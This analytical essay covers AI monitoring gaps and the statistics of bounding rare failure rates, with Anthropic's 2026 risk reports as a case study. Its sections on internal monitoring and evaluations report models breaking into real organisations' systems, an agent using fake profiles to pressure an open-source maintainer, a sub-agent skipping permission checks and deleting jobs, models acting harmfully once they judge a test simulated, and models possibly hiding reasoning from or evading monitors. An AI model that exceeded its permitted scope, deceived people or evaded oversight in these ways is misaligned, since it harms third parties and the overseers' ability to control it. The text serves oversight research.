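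Hostile users can remove the marks or build agents that never had them. The proposals would therefore help most with accidents, disputes and the agent's own failures, where the people involved have no reason to tamper with the records. A supplier could refuse orders from agents without a valid signature, but it would first have to distinguish an unsigned agent from a person using a web browser.

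## Gaps inside the developer's own systems

In 2026 Anthropic found large gaps in the monitoring of its own systems, even though a developer's own computers ought to be the easiest place to monitor. No customer contract forbids the company to keep records there, no reseller hides the user, and the company can hold every log that an agentic pipeline produces. The most detailed account of the gaps is the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers events up to 15 July and includes models that only the company's staff use.

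### Contractors without classifiers

Developers pay people to talk to their models and judge the answers, then train the models on those judgements. Outside vendors supply many of these people to Anthropic. In May 2025 the company first deployed models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not cover the platforms these contractors used. The Next Web quotes the report's estimate that roughly 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The vendors had vetted them, but often too weakly to stop even an attacker with few resources, and Anthropic concedes that such an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor.

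The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers flagged, so no warning reached a reviewer. An empty log was therefore not evidence of good behaviour, just as an absence of flags in Yoruba would not be. Anthropic could probably have found the fault early by sending a known harmful request through the platform and checking whether a flag arrived.

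Anthropic had kept the conversations, so it could examine them afterwards. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message that people had sent in those eleven months for harmful biological content, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have served either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, but no clearly concerning misuse.

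This is good evidence against frequent, plain misuse. The review covered all the traffic, so what it could miss depends mainly on Sonnet 5's sensitivity. If the model flags nine in ten harmful conversations, the chance that it would miss three such conversations in a row is one in 1,000. If it flags only half, the chance is one in eight. Anthropic could estimate that sensitivity better by planting harmful examples, or by having people read some of the transcripts that Sonnet 5 did not flag.

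The red-teaming transcripts arguably deserved a closer look. Red-teamers request dangerous material as part of their job, so the role is a convenient cover, and Anthropic mentions that a malicious applicant could have used it. Suppose ten of the 378 transcripts came from someone who wanted the answers. A random sample of 30 would include at least one of those ten only about 57% of the time. Even then, the reader might not recognise it, because a sincere request can be worded the same way as a pretended one.

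Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and a weapons project would need help over weeks. But a contractor could have returned for many short conversations, and reading transcripts one at a time would not reveal that.

An outside tip in April 2026 led Anthropic to a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks the key also gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, with no biological classifiers running. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks.

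The classifier gap also undermined a safety argument that Anthropic had already published. In February, the first edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) said the risk of its models helping somebody make a known kind of chemical or biological weapon was "very low but not negligible". The protections it listed included real-time classifiers and manual vetting of users exempt from them. The contractors were in effect 50,000 exempt users whom Anthropic had not vetted. In August, Anthropic wrote that the February edition "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and changed the February rating to "low".

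No reader could have corrected for this in February, because the argument was sound for the traffic it described and nobody at Anthropic had thought to include the missing channel. It is hard to tell how large the correction is because, as the blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, no strict definition separates "very low" from "low". Anthropic's more useful conclusion may be that the discovery implies an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

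### Sampling internal use

Anthropic's staff use Claude heavily for programming and research, often as an agent that works for long periods without supervision. The main worry here is misalignment, meaning that the model itself acts in ways its developer would reject. Two automated offline monitors look for signs of it, such as deceiving the user, sabotaging a task or weakening security. The older monitor reads only what the model writes, including its reasoning. The newer one also reads the prompt and examines everything the older one flags.

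Neither monitor examines all internal traffic. The rates below come from Anthropic's description, which thezvi quotes, and the rud.is security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives the same figures. The rates apply to most internal users, and one piece of work can fall into several rows. The last column assumes that the monitor samples each event independently.

| Internal traffic | Share sampled | Events needed for a 95% chance of sampling at least one |
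|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning in the most common agent software | 100% | 1 |
| Potentially consequential actions in the most common coding agents | 25% | 11 |
| Other tool-using work with extended reasoning | 5% | 59 |
| Other tool-using traffic | 0.2% | 1,497 |
| All traffic | 0.02%, not consistently | 14,978 |

If a monitor samples a share *p* of the traffic, the chance that it samples none of *n* bad events is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For this chance to fall to 5%, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.002, that is −2.996 / −0.002002, or about 1,500. If the detector flags half of the bad events it reads, about 3,000 must occur for a 95% chance of at least one flag.

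A second stage filters common false alarms out of the flagged cases and passes the most concerning ones to researchers, who read about 50 a week. According to thezvi, this stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but it also discards some true detections.

The low rates are less alarming than they look on their own, because Anthropic samples most heavily where an agent can do the most damage. According to rud.is, about half of the text from agent software eventually reaches the newer monitor. Sampling also suits Anthropic's argument in the report that it would probably prevent catastrophic harm from a misaligned model in internal use. As thezvi summarises the reasoning, the model would have to think about its plan a great deal to succeed even once, and a monitor would catch at least one of those thoughts. If 0.2% of tool calls are sampled, the chance of including at least one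 bad call is 86% when a model misbehaves in 1,000 separate calls, but only one in 500 when it issues a single destructive command.

thezvi doubts that the early signs would stand out from the milder misbehaviour that the company already sees and tolerates. The monitors also depend on the model's written reasoning, and Anthropic found that errors in training may have made this less reliable. Its training software had accidentally let the reasoning influence the model's reward, in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A model trained in this way may learn to leave incriminating thoughts out. Anthropic had believed more than once that it had removed nearly all such errors, only to find more. In April 2026 it froze changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software, as Anthropic explained in August.

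A higher sampling rate does not help when work is not logged. In one incident in the August report, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started sub-agents that skipped the usual permission checks and were also unmonitored. One of them deleted many computing jobs, and staff discovered the problem when they noticed the jobs were missing.

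Anthropic believes that the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. It cannot confirm this because there is no monitoring record of the incident, whereas the contractors' conversations remained available for later review. A less noticeable failure there, such as a small change to somebody's research data, might never have been discovered. According to rud.is, blocking controls that Anthropic has since introduced would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from skipping permission checks. At the time of the report, offline monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of the sensitive clusters.

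### Evaluation environments

Before releasing a model, developers and outside testers give it tasks such as breaking into an imaginary company's network. They run these evaluations in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and turn off the model's safeguards against hacking to measure what it can do. The tests reward persistence and ingenuity, and testers may repeat them thousands of times. These conditions can make an evaluation riskier than ordinary use.

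On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that escaped OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face, which prompted Anthropic to review its own test records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had reached the internet from or through an outside company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Somebody had left the internet connection open by mistake, so the models did not have to break out.

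The set-up also misled the models, because the testers had told Claude that it had no internet access and, in one case, the imaginary target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic does not regard this as a full excuse. Its preliminary investigation found that the models may have interpreted evidence of a real connection in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and that they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

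Anthropic did not notice these break-ins until it carried out the review, as thezvi points out. Anthropic acknowledges that it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated checks only on a sample of transcripts afterwards. rud.is says the incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating were in the internal traffic sampled at 0.2%. This is doubtful, since they happened in external test environments and the Risk Report treats monitoring of evaluations separately.

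Anthropic's review covered 141,006 test runs. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, describes the figure this way in a letter to Anthropic, but thezvi takes it to be the number of runs in which a model had unintended internet access, which would be a far worse finding. Casar's office complains that Anthropic has not explained which period, models and types of evaluation the runs cover, or whether it can affirm that there were only three incidents. Without those details, the figure cannot be used to bound any particular model's failure rate.

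A different incident took place at UK AISI, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. rud.is reports that the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times between 25 and 28 July, using several models. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets on the internet. The most serious case was an attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project. A second letter from the Office of Rep. Casar describes how the agent created fake online profiles and used them to pressure the project's maintainer.

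In this case, the tester held the records, and Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its Risk Report ten days after the institute's disclosure. Even complete monitoring of a developer's own systems can miss what its unreleased or unprotected models do at another organisation. The developer knows about such tests, so it can at least make monitoring a condition of access.

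Anthropic has since paused outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models, and resumed them after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Testers should cut off internet access by default and verify the configuration before each evaluation. They should also check that each task is solvable, because a model that cannot complete a task often looks for ways around it. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that it has no access. A monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and if the model leaves the permitted scope, it should alert a person and end the exercise.

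For its internal evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts from recent internal evaluations. In tests that used Anthropic's own sandbox software, the monitors found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside resources. They did find configuration mistakes that models had exploited, none of which led to a break-in elsewhere.

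A model that receives lower rewards whenever a monitor catches it may learn to evade the monitor instead of behaving better, so Anthropic modified the classifier for training to avoid creating that incentive. At the end of August, some high-risk training environments were still on hold pending a manual review or a newer version of the classifier.

The incidents also affected Anthropic's overall assessment of misalignment risk. In February, the company rated the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models, and warned that errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes showed a standard of rigour that would not be good enough for more capable models. In August, Anthropic changed the rating to "low" because of the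 recent incidents, but added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

That position is odd for a safety case, since the conclusion is more pessimistic than the argument for it, but it is defensible. Each incident had exposed a process that the company trusted too much, which is a reason to trust the remaining arguments less even if nobody can name the faulty step.

### What other developers have disclosed

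The published record does not show that Anthropic is more careless than its competitors. The Next Web observed in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps.

OpenAI has also disclosed that its models escaped a sealed sandbox and reached Hugging Face by exploiting a previously unknown software vulnerability, whereas Anthropic's models used a connection that was already open. By mid-August OpenAI had reported two more models escaping from tests. It has also described how use by its own staff exposed misbehaviour that its pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI's first disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records, and without that search the three break-ins might still be unknown.

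The number of published failures, like the number of flags a monitor raises, depends on how hard somebody looks as well as on how much goes wrong. Suppose two developers each have ten gaps and close every gap they find. The first finds six and publishes all of them, while the second finds two and publishes one. A reader who judged them by publications alone would think the first developer six times as careless, although it has four gaps left and the second has eight.

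UK AISI's results could be misread in a similar way. Of the 19 harmful actions it recorded, Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol took two. These are counts of actions, and one run can contain several. Comparing the models would require knowing how many runs each had, and both would have to be run under the same conditions.

Anthropic's candour does not replace an independent check, because the company chose what to publish and redacted parts of the report. It asked an instance of Mythos 5, with access to internal documents and messages, to review the draft section on misalignment. The model called the section candid and largely faithful, but judged one part "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had removed an especially informative incident. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. They carry some weight because they went against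 the company's interest, but a developer's own model is a poor substitute for an outside auditor.

A staff member of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, spent three weeks in February and March attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring pipeline and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. At the end of August, Anthropic was planning to work with METR on an independent review of the summer's incidents. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an external review of the Risk Report but had not done so when the August edition came out.

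## What a record without failures proves

Suppose a developer draws 3,000 conversations at random, has people read every one, and finds no failures. The simplest estimate of the failure rate is zero, but a model that fails once in 10,000 conversations would produce the same clean record about three times in four. So the developer can't conclude that the model never fails, but it can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate if several assumptions hold.

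### The rule of three

If a model fails with probability *p* in each conversation, and the conversations are independent of one another, the chance that *n* of them all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. For 3,000 conversations without a failure, the bound is about one failure in 1,000.

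Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is associated with Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 medical journal article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In 1995, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication with an operation, but only for more than 30 patients, because the rule is less accurate for small numbers. For ten patients, the rule gives 30% and the exact equation gives 26%.

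Eypasch and colleagues call 3/*n* the "maximum risk", which is too strong. A developer who used this procedure on many models would get a bound below the true rate in at most 5% of cases, but would not know which ones. The chance that this particular model's rate is below one in 1,000 is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what was known about the model beforehand. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the corresponding lower bound is zero. A clean record is therefore also compatible with a model that never fails.

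Published test collections for AI models are too small to rule out rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight of them, the largest with 2,100 prompts. If a model gave no harmful replies to 2,100 prompts, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful replies would be one in 701. On StrongREJECT, a collection of 313 prompts, a model that produces harm once in 1,000 prompts would get a clean record 73% of the time. A tester would need almost 3,000 prompts to reduce that chance to 5%.

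Bounding a failure rate at one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. At that rate, an assistant with a billion uses a day could fail 1,000 times a day. In general, *n* trials without a failure are compatible with up to about 3*N*/*n* failures in the next *N* uses, so even a clean test as large as a whole day's use would be compatible with three failures the next day. Only deployment produces records on that scale, which is a strong reason to monitor it. But *n* counts only the records somebody has examined. If the developer examines one in 1,000 of a day's billion uses and finds no failures, the bound is three in a million, or 3,000 failures a day.

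### When there are a few failures

The same reasoning works when the record contains some failures. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound for *k* failures in *n* trials is the rate at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer has fallen to 5%:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* trials fail. With no failures, only the term (1 − *p*)ⁿ remains. When failures are rare, the bound is close to a fixed number divided by *n*, and this number replaces the 3 in the rule of three.

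| Failures seen | Bound | Trials needed to bound the rate at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 7.8 million |
| 10 | 17.0/*n* | 17.0 million |

After the review that uncovered its models' break-ins, Anthropic reported three incidents in 141,006 test runs, an observed rate of 2.1 in 100,000. If the runs were independent and Anthropic found every incident, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 5.5 in 100,000. One incident happened in four separate runs, so six runs were affected. Counting affected runs instead of incidents raises the upper bound to 8.4 in 100,000.

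Anthropic (2026) later reported that its original review had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Four incidents in 481 million give a bound of 1.9 in 100 million, almost 2,900 times lower than the bound from the original review. But the larger collection includes training runs, logs from sub-agents and many evaluations that had nothing to do with hacking. We can therefore infer little from the new bound about how often a model breaks into a real system when testers ask it to hack and leave the internet connected.

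### The limits of testing

Aircraft engineers faced the problem of very rare failures long before AI developers did. The usual requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of such a failure. But it is difficult to demonstrate that complex software meets the requirement.

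Suppose a program has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, and an observer had no prior opinion about its reliability. The observer should then put the chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 clean hours, but only one chance in 11 of another 10,000. To expect an even chance of a billion clean hours, the observer would first have to watch a billion clean hours, or about 114,000 years. Other statistical methods change the result by a factor of ten at most, which makes little difference.

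In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated that testers running 10,000 copies of a flight system at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. They considered testing feasible only when a system seldom receives an input and testers can run each input quickly. At one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, testing would take 16 days.

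Short chat requests come fairly close to this exception because a developer can run many copies of a model in parallel, but long agentic tasks do not. The runs behind Anthropic's four incidents each took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Three million ten-hour runs would take 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years of running time divided among the developer's machines. Butler and Finelli also note that somebody has to decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. The rule of three assumes that this judgement is always right, but real detectors miss failures.

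### Adding prior confidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before testing it. Littlewood and Strigini accept that this knowledge could make up for a short test, but it would have to be very strong. An engineer who wants to claim an even chance of a million hours without failure, after testing for only 1,000, must essentially have believed that claim before the test.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a modest statement of confidence. It assumes the worst about everything that statement leaves open, then takes the clean record into account. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed it in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), partly in response to the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. Experts could not agree that the reactor's protection software would fail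 at most once in 10,000 demands. Some seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident of this figure, they could safely treat one in 1,000 as certain. Bishop and colleagues worked out when such reasoning is justified.

Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − *x* that the failure probability is at most *y*, and will say nothing more. Before any testing, the worst case consistent with this is that the probability is exactly *y* if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. The expected failure probability is then *y*(1 − *x*) + *x*. A single clean demand rules out certain failure, so the worst case for the remaining doubt moves to some lower value *z*. After *n* clean demands, the expected probability of failure on the next one is

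[*y*(1 − *y*)ⁿ(1 − *x*) + *z*(1 − *z*)ⁿ*x*] / [(1 − *y*)ⁿ(1 − *x*) + (1 − *z*)ⁿ*x*]

with *z* chosen to make the result as large as possible. If *z* is very high, the clean record makes it implausible. If *z* is very low, it does little harm. The worst value lies in between and falls as the record grows.

The middle columns below show results for *y* = 0.05%. The last column shows the 95% upper bound from the clean record alone. That bound measures something different, so the comparison is only rough.

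| Clean demands | Expected failure probability, 90% prior confidence | Expected failure probability, 99% prior confidence | Upper bound without prior confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.05% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.42% | 0.085% | 26% |
| 100 | 0.089% | 0.054% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.054% | 0.050% | 0.30% |

The result never falls below *y*, however long the clean record becomes, because the expert has not said how far below *y* the true value might be. An expert who assigns some probability to the software having no faults at all can get a result below *y*. Assigning such a probability may be sensible for a small, carefully checked program, but hardly for a language model.

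Early in a system's operation, assessors' doubt about a claimed failure rate matters more than the rate itself. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives an example in which assessors are 80% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the lowest expected rate they can justify is about one in 10,000. Claiming a lower rate with the same 80% confidence would barely reduce that figure. A developer with a strong safety argument may therefore gain more by checking whether the argument is sound than by extending it to a lower failure rate.

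Even the initial confidence is hard to justify for language models. A developer might point to the success of its earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer with no prior opinion should expect it to succeed next time with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successful models, that probability is about 92%, but this assumes that the next model is like the others, and a model with new abilities may not be.

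Too much caution can also distort decisions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several rule-of-three bounds compounds their pessimism. Suppose a developer reads 3,000 clean conversations in each of ten languages and expects a million conversations in each. The bound for each language is one failure in 1,000 conversations, so the ten bounds add up to 10,000 failures. The pooled record of 30,000 clean conversations allows only about 1,000. The separate bounds are right for checking each language, but all ten languages are very unlikely to be at their limits at once. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* goes further and recommends using everything known instead of a deliberately cautious bound. For a safety case, this is an improvement only if other people can check where the knowledge came from.

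### Where language models break the assumptions

The formulas so far treat each use as an independent draw from a fixed system, with the same mix of inputs in testing as in deployment. These assumptions hold only approximately for aircraft software, and much less well for language models.

Uses are not independent when one cause affects many of them. Suppose a developer writes 3,000 test scenarios and runs each 1,000 times. If every run is independent, three million clean results bound the failure rate at one in a million. If the outcome depends only on the scenario, the developer has run only 3,000 trials, and the bound is one in 1,000. The right bound is probably somewhere between the two, and the developer can't tell where from the number of runs. Anthropic's break-ins had a shared cause, since all four occurred in evaluations built by the same outside company, with the internet left connected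 by mistake.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why software failures cluster. Difficult inputs often arrive one after another, and an initial error can corrupt the program's internal state and cause more errors. Both happen in long conversations, where a model's early mistake stays in the text it reads at every later step. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, note that even small departures from independence can have a large effect on the assessment.

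Salako and Zhao also find that a clean record can eventually lower an assessor's confidence. This happens when the assessor begins with too little confidence in the system and thinks successes may come in long streaks. An unreliable system whose failures cluster could produce such a streak, and this explanation may fit better the longer the streak lasts. They therefore advise assessors to check that their initial confidence is high enough before paying for the tests.

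Developers also change their models, and the instructions, tools and classifiers around them. Suppose a company releases a new version every month, examines three million conversations with each, and finds no failures. After a year it has 36 million clean conversations, which bound the average failure rate over the year at one in 12 million. For the current version alone, the bound is still one in a million. The company can apply the longer record to the current version only if it can show that this version is no worse than the earlier ones. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) studies arguments of this kind, which require evidence about what changed.

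Versions can differ considerably. In a simulated hacking exercise modelled on the incidents, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These newer models are better, but another change, even a repair, could make things worse. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad fix can make software, and that running the software for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix. A developer that patches a failure and then reports no failures since should count only the trials after the patch.

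The simulated exercise also shows how much a failure rate depends on the inputs. A model that does something harmful in most runs of one scenario may almost never do so in ordinary use. If such scenarios make up one use in 1,000, and the model fails in 10% of them, the overall rate is one in 10,000. A test that included no such scenarios could still run three million trials without a failure, which would appear to show that the rate is at most one in a million. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. It says that building evaluations that represent deployment is an open research problem.

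Random sampling from deployment records solves this problem only for uses that leave a record, at least until people start using the model differently. A developer also can't rely on a model to behave in a test as it would in real use. In Anthropic's simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, and the company is cautious about what this means for real systems.

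A bound on the failure rate in random use doesn't limit what people can achieve when they search for failures. Suppose only one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards. Someone who tries 10,000 prompts at random has a 1% chance of finding one. An attacker instead keeps whatever almost worked, changes it and tries again. Once a prompt works, thousands of other people can copy it, so the failure rate may rise sharply without any change to the model.

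A developer can still use the rule of three here if it counts attacks instead of prompts. If 30 expert teams each spend a week trying to defeat the safeguards and all fail, the developer can put an upper bound of about 10% on the chance that a similar team succeeds. The bound assumes that the teams worked independently and that real attackers are no more skilled or patient. Thirty such attempts are expensive, and 10% is still a high risk if the harm is severe.

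### Campaigns of many attempts

Testers can get more from a few tests by dividing a dangerous task into stages, or milestones. They set up the situation an agent would face at the start of each milestone and run the agent from there several times. If every run fails, completing a four-milestone task would take four unlikely successes. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines how much such a record proves about a campaign in which the agent can keep trying.

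How quickly risk grows with more attempts depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. In a task with four milestones, an agent that has to start over after every failure needs four successes in a row, while one that keeps its progress needs four in total. With a small success probability *p* at each of *k* milestones and *B* attempts, the chance of completing the task is about *Bp*ᵏ if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning and about (*Bp*)ᵏ/*k*! if it keeps its progress. For four milestones, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk in the first case and multiplies it by 16 in the second.

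Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a 2024 evaluation of Google's Gemini 1.0 models on a task called "Implement paper". The models failed all ten unguided runs at each of four milestones. Those forty failures are compatible, at 97.5% confidence, with a success probability of up to 8.8% at every milestone, since 0.912⁴⁰ is about 0.025. They then calculate how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might reach 1%.

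| What a failure erases | Attempts the record supports |
|---|---|
| All progress | 169, by an analytic bound |
| All progress | 185, by a computer-assisted proof |
| Only the failed attempt | 10 |

An attempt here means one try at one milestone, not a run through the whole task. A campaign of *B* attempts has at most *B* − 3 places where four successes in a row could begin, each with probability 0.088⁴, or about 0.00006, so the analytic bound reaches 1% at just over 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the chance of at least four successes is about 0.8% after ten attempts, 1.2% after 11, and over 99.9% after 169.

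To show that the chance of completing a four-milestone task over a million attempts is below one in 10,000, a tester would need about 1,200 clean runs if failures erase all progress, and about 16 million if progress is kept.

People who misuse a model usually keep at least some of their progress when an attempt fails. They can save working code, note what they have learned and go back to the step that failed, so for most digital tasks the smaller figure of ten attempts seems more realistic. A step that exposes the attacker or destroys scarce equipment would be an exception. A developer can also set the attacker back, for example by closing the account, but only if it notices the attempt and the attacker can't resume the work elsewhere.

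Even ten attempts may be too many, because the calculation relies on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, that the success probability measured from the prepared starting points is at least as high as the agent's chance of success at the same milestone in deployment, whatever has happened up to then. The tests do not check this. An agent that reaches a milestone by itself may have gathered useful information on the way, and an agent may also find a route that skips a milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier research in which milestone tests understated how often agents completed whole tasks.

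Even if the assumption holds on average, multiplying the success rates for each milestone can give the wrong answer. Suppose 1% of campaigns use a trick that makes every attempt succeed, and all other attempts fail. A tester who starts a fresh campaign for each run will measure a 1% success rate at each milestone. For a task with two milestones and two attempts, multiplying these rates gives one in 10,000. The true figure is one in 100, because a campaign with the trick passes both milestones.

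## Estimating what a monitor missed

A developer with a large log usually runs a detector over it and has people check only the records it flags. The unflagged records, often more than 99% of the total, may contain failures that the detector missed. Lawyers have a similar problem in US lawsuits, where each side has to hand over relevant documents from what may be millions of emails. Each side finds them with search terms or software, and the other side wants to know how many the search missed.

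### Sampling the unflagged records

Lawyers use an elusion test to estimate what a document search missed. The test starts from the null set, which the law firm Sidley describes as the documents that matched no search term, plus those that reviewers read and judged irrelevant. Someone reads a random sample of this set, and the share of relevant documents in the sample is the elusion rate. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* describes a decision in which Judge Johnston ordered such a test. The judge found the test reasonable and proportional, according to the law firm Hunton, and the other side could ask for more documents if the sample contained relevant ones.

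ACEDS, an association of specialists in this work, gives an example in which reviewers find three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078. The 95% confidence interval for the elusion rate is 0.06% to 0.81%, or 60 to 810 relevant documents in a discard pile of 100,000. Since the search had already found about 4,000 relevant documents, its sensitivity (lawyers call it recall) was between 83% and 99%, which is good enough for most lawsuits.

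The test is much less informative when failures are rare. Suppose reviewers have confirmed 100 failures among the flagged conversations in a log of 10 million. If they then read 30,000 random unflagged conversations and find no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one in 10,000 on the failure rate, so the detector may have missed up to about 1,000. Its sensitivity could be anywhere from 9% to 100%. To show that it is at least 50%, the reviewers would need a sample of about 300,000 with no failures. A single failure in the original 30,000 would suggest that the detector had missed about 333.

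The same arithmetic applies to the 133 million contractor exchanges that Claude Sonnet 5 searched after Anthropic discovered the gap in its biological classifiers. The Next Web mentions no human review of a sample of the exchanges that the model didn't flag. If staff had read 3,000 of those at random and found nothing harmful, about 133,000 harmful exchanges could still have remained.

Ruling out ten or more missed harmful exchanges would take far more reading. If ten remain and staff read a share *f* of the total, the chance that they miss all ten is (1 − *f*)¹⁰, which falls to 5% only when *f* reaches 26%, or about 34 million exchanges. At a minute each, one person would need nearly 290 years of full-time work to read them. An elusion test can therefore show that a detector isn't missing failures on a massive scale, but not that only a handful got through.

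These bounds also hold only if reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they recognise only half, the bound of 1,000 becomes 2,000. Reviewers who know that a batch comes from the unflagged pile may expect to find nothing and read carelessly, so it helps to mix in some flagged records without telling them which is which.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample (a sample of the unflagged records) can overestimate sensitivity when used alone, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already judged relevant or irrelevant. Suppose a detector flags 150 real failures, reviewers wrongly dismiss 50 of them, and the detector misses another 50. An elusion sample alone would suggest that the process caught 100 of 150 failures, or 67%, when it actually caught 100 of 200, or 50%.

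A developer should also decide in advance what to do if the sample turns up a failure. In a patent dispute over neck-worn fans, a sample turned up two documents, and the company that had found them refused to search any further. According to the decision published by FindLaw, the company argued that the wider search the other side wanted would not target anything even remotely connected to the two documents.

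### Correcting a flag rate

Reading samples is slow, so a developer may prefer to estimate the number of failures from the number of flags. This requires the detector's sensitivity and also its specificity, the share of harmless records that it correctly leaves unflagged. Flags come from two sources:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests:

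true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction works well when failures are common, but when they are rare, nearly all flags are false alarms and the numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers. One of Anthropic's internal monitors flagged about 1% of the traffic it read in spring 2026. The table shows what that flag rate would imply if the monitor's sensitivity were 90%.

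| Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | −0.11% |
| 99.0% | 0 |
| 99.1% | 0.11% |
| 99.5% | 0.56% |
| 99.9% | 1.00% |

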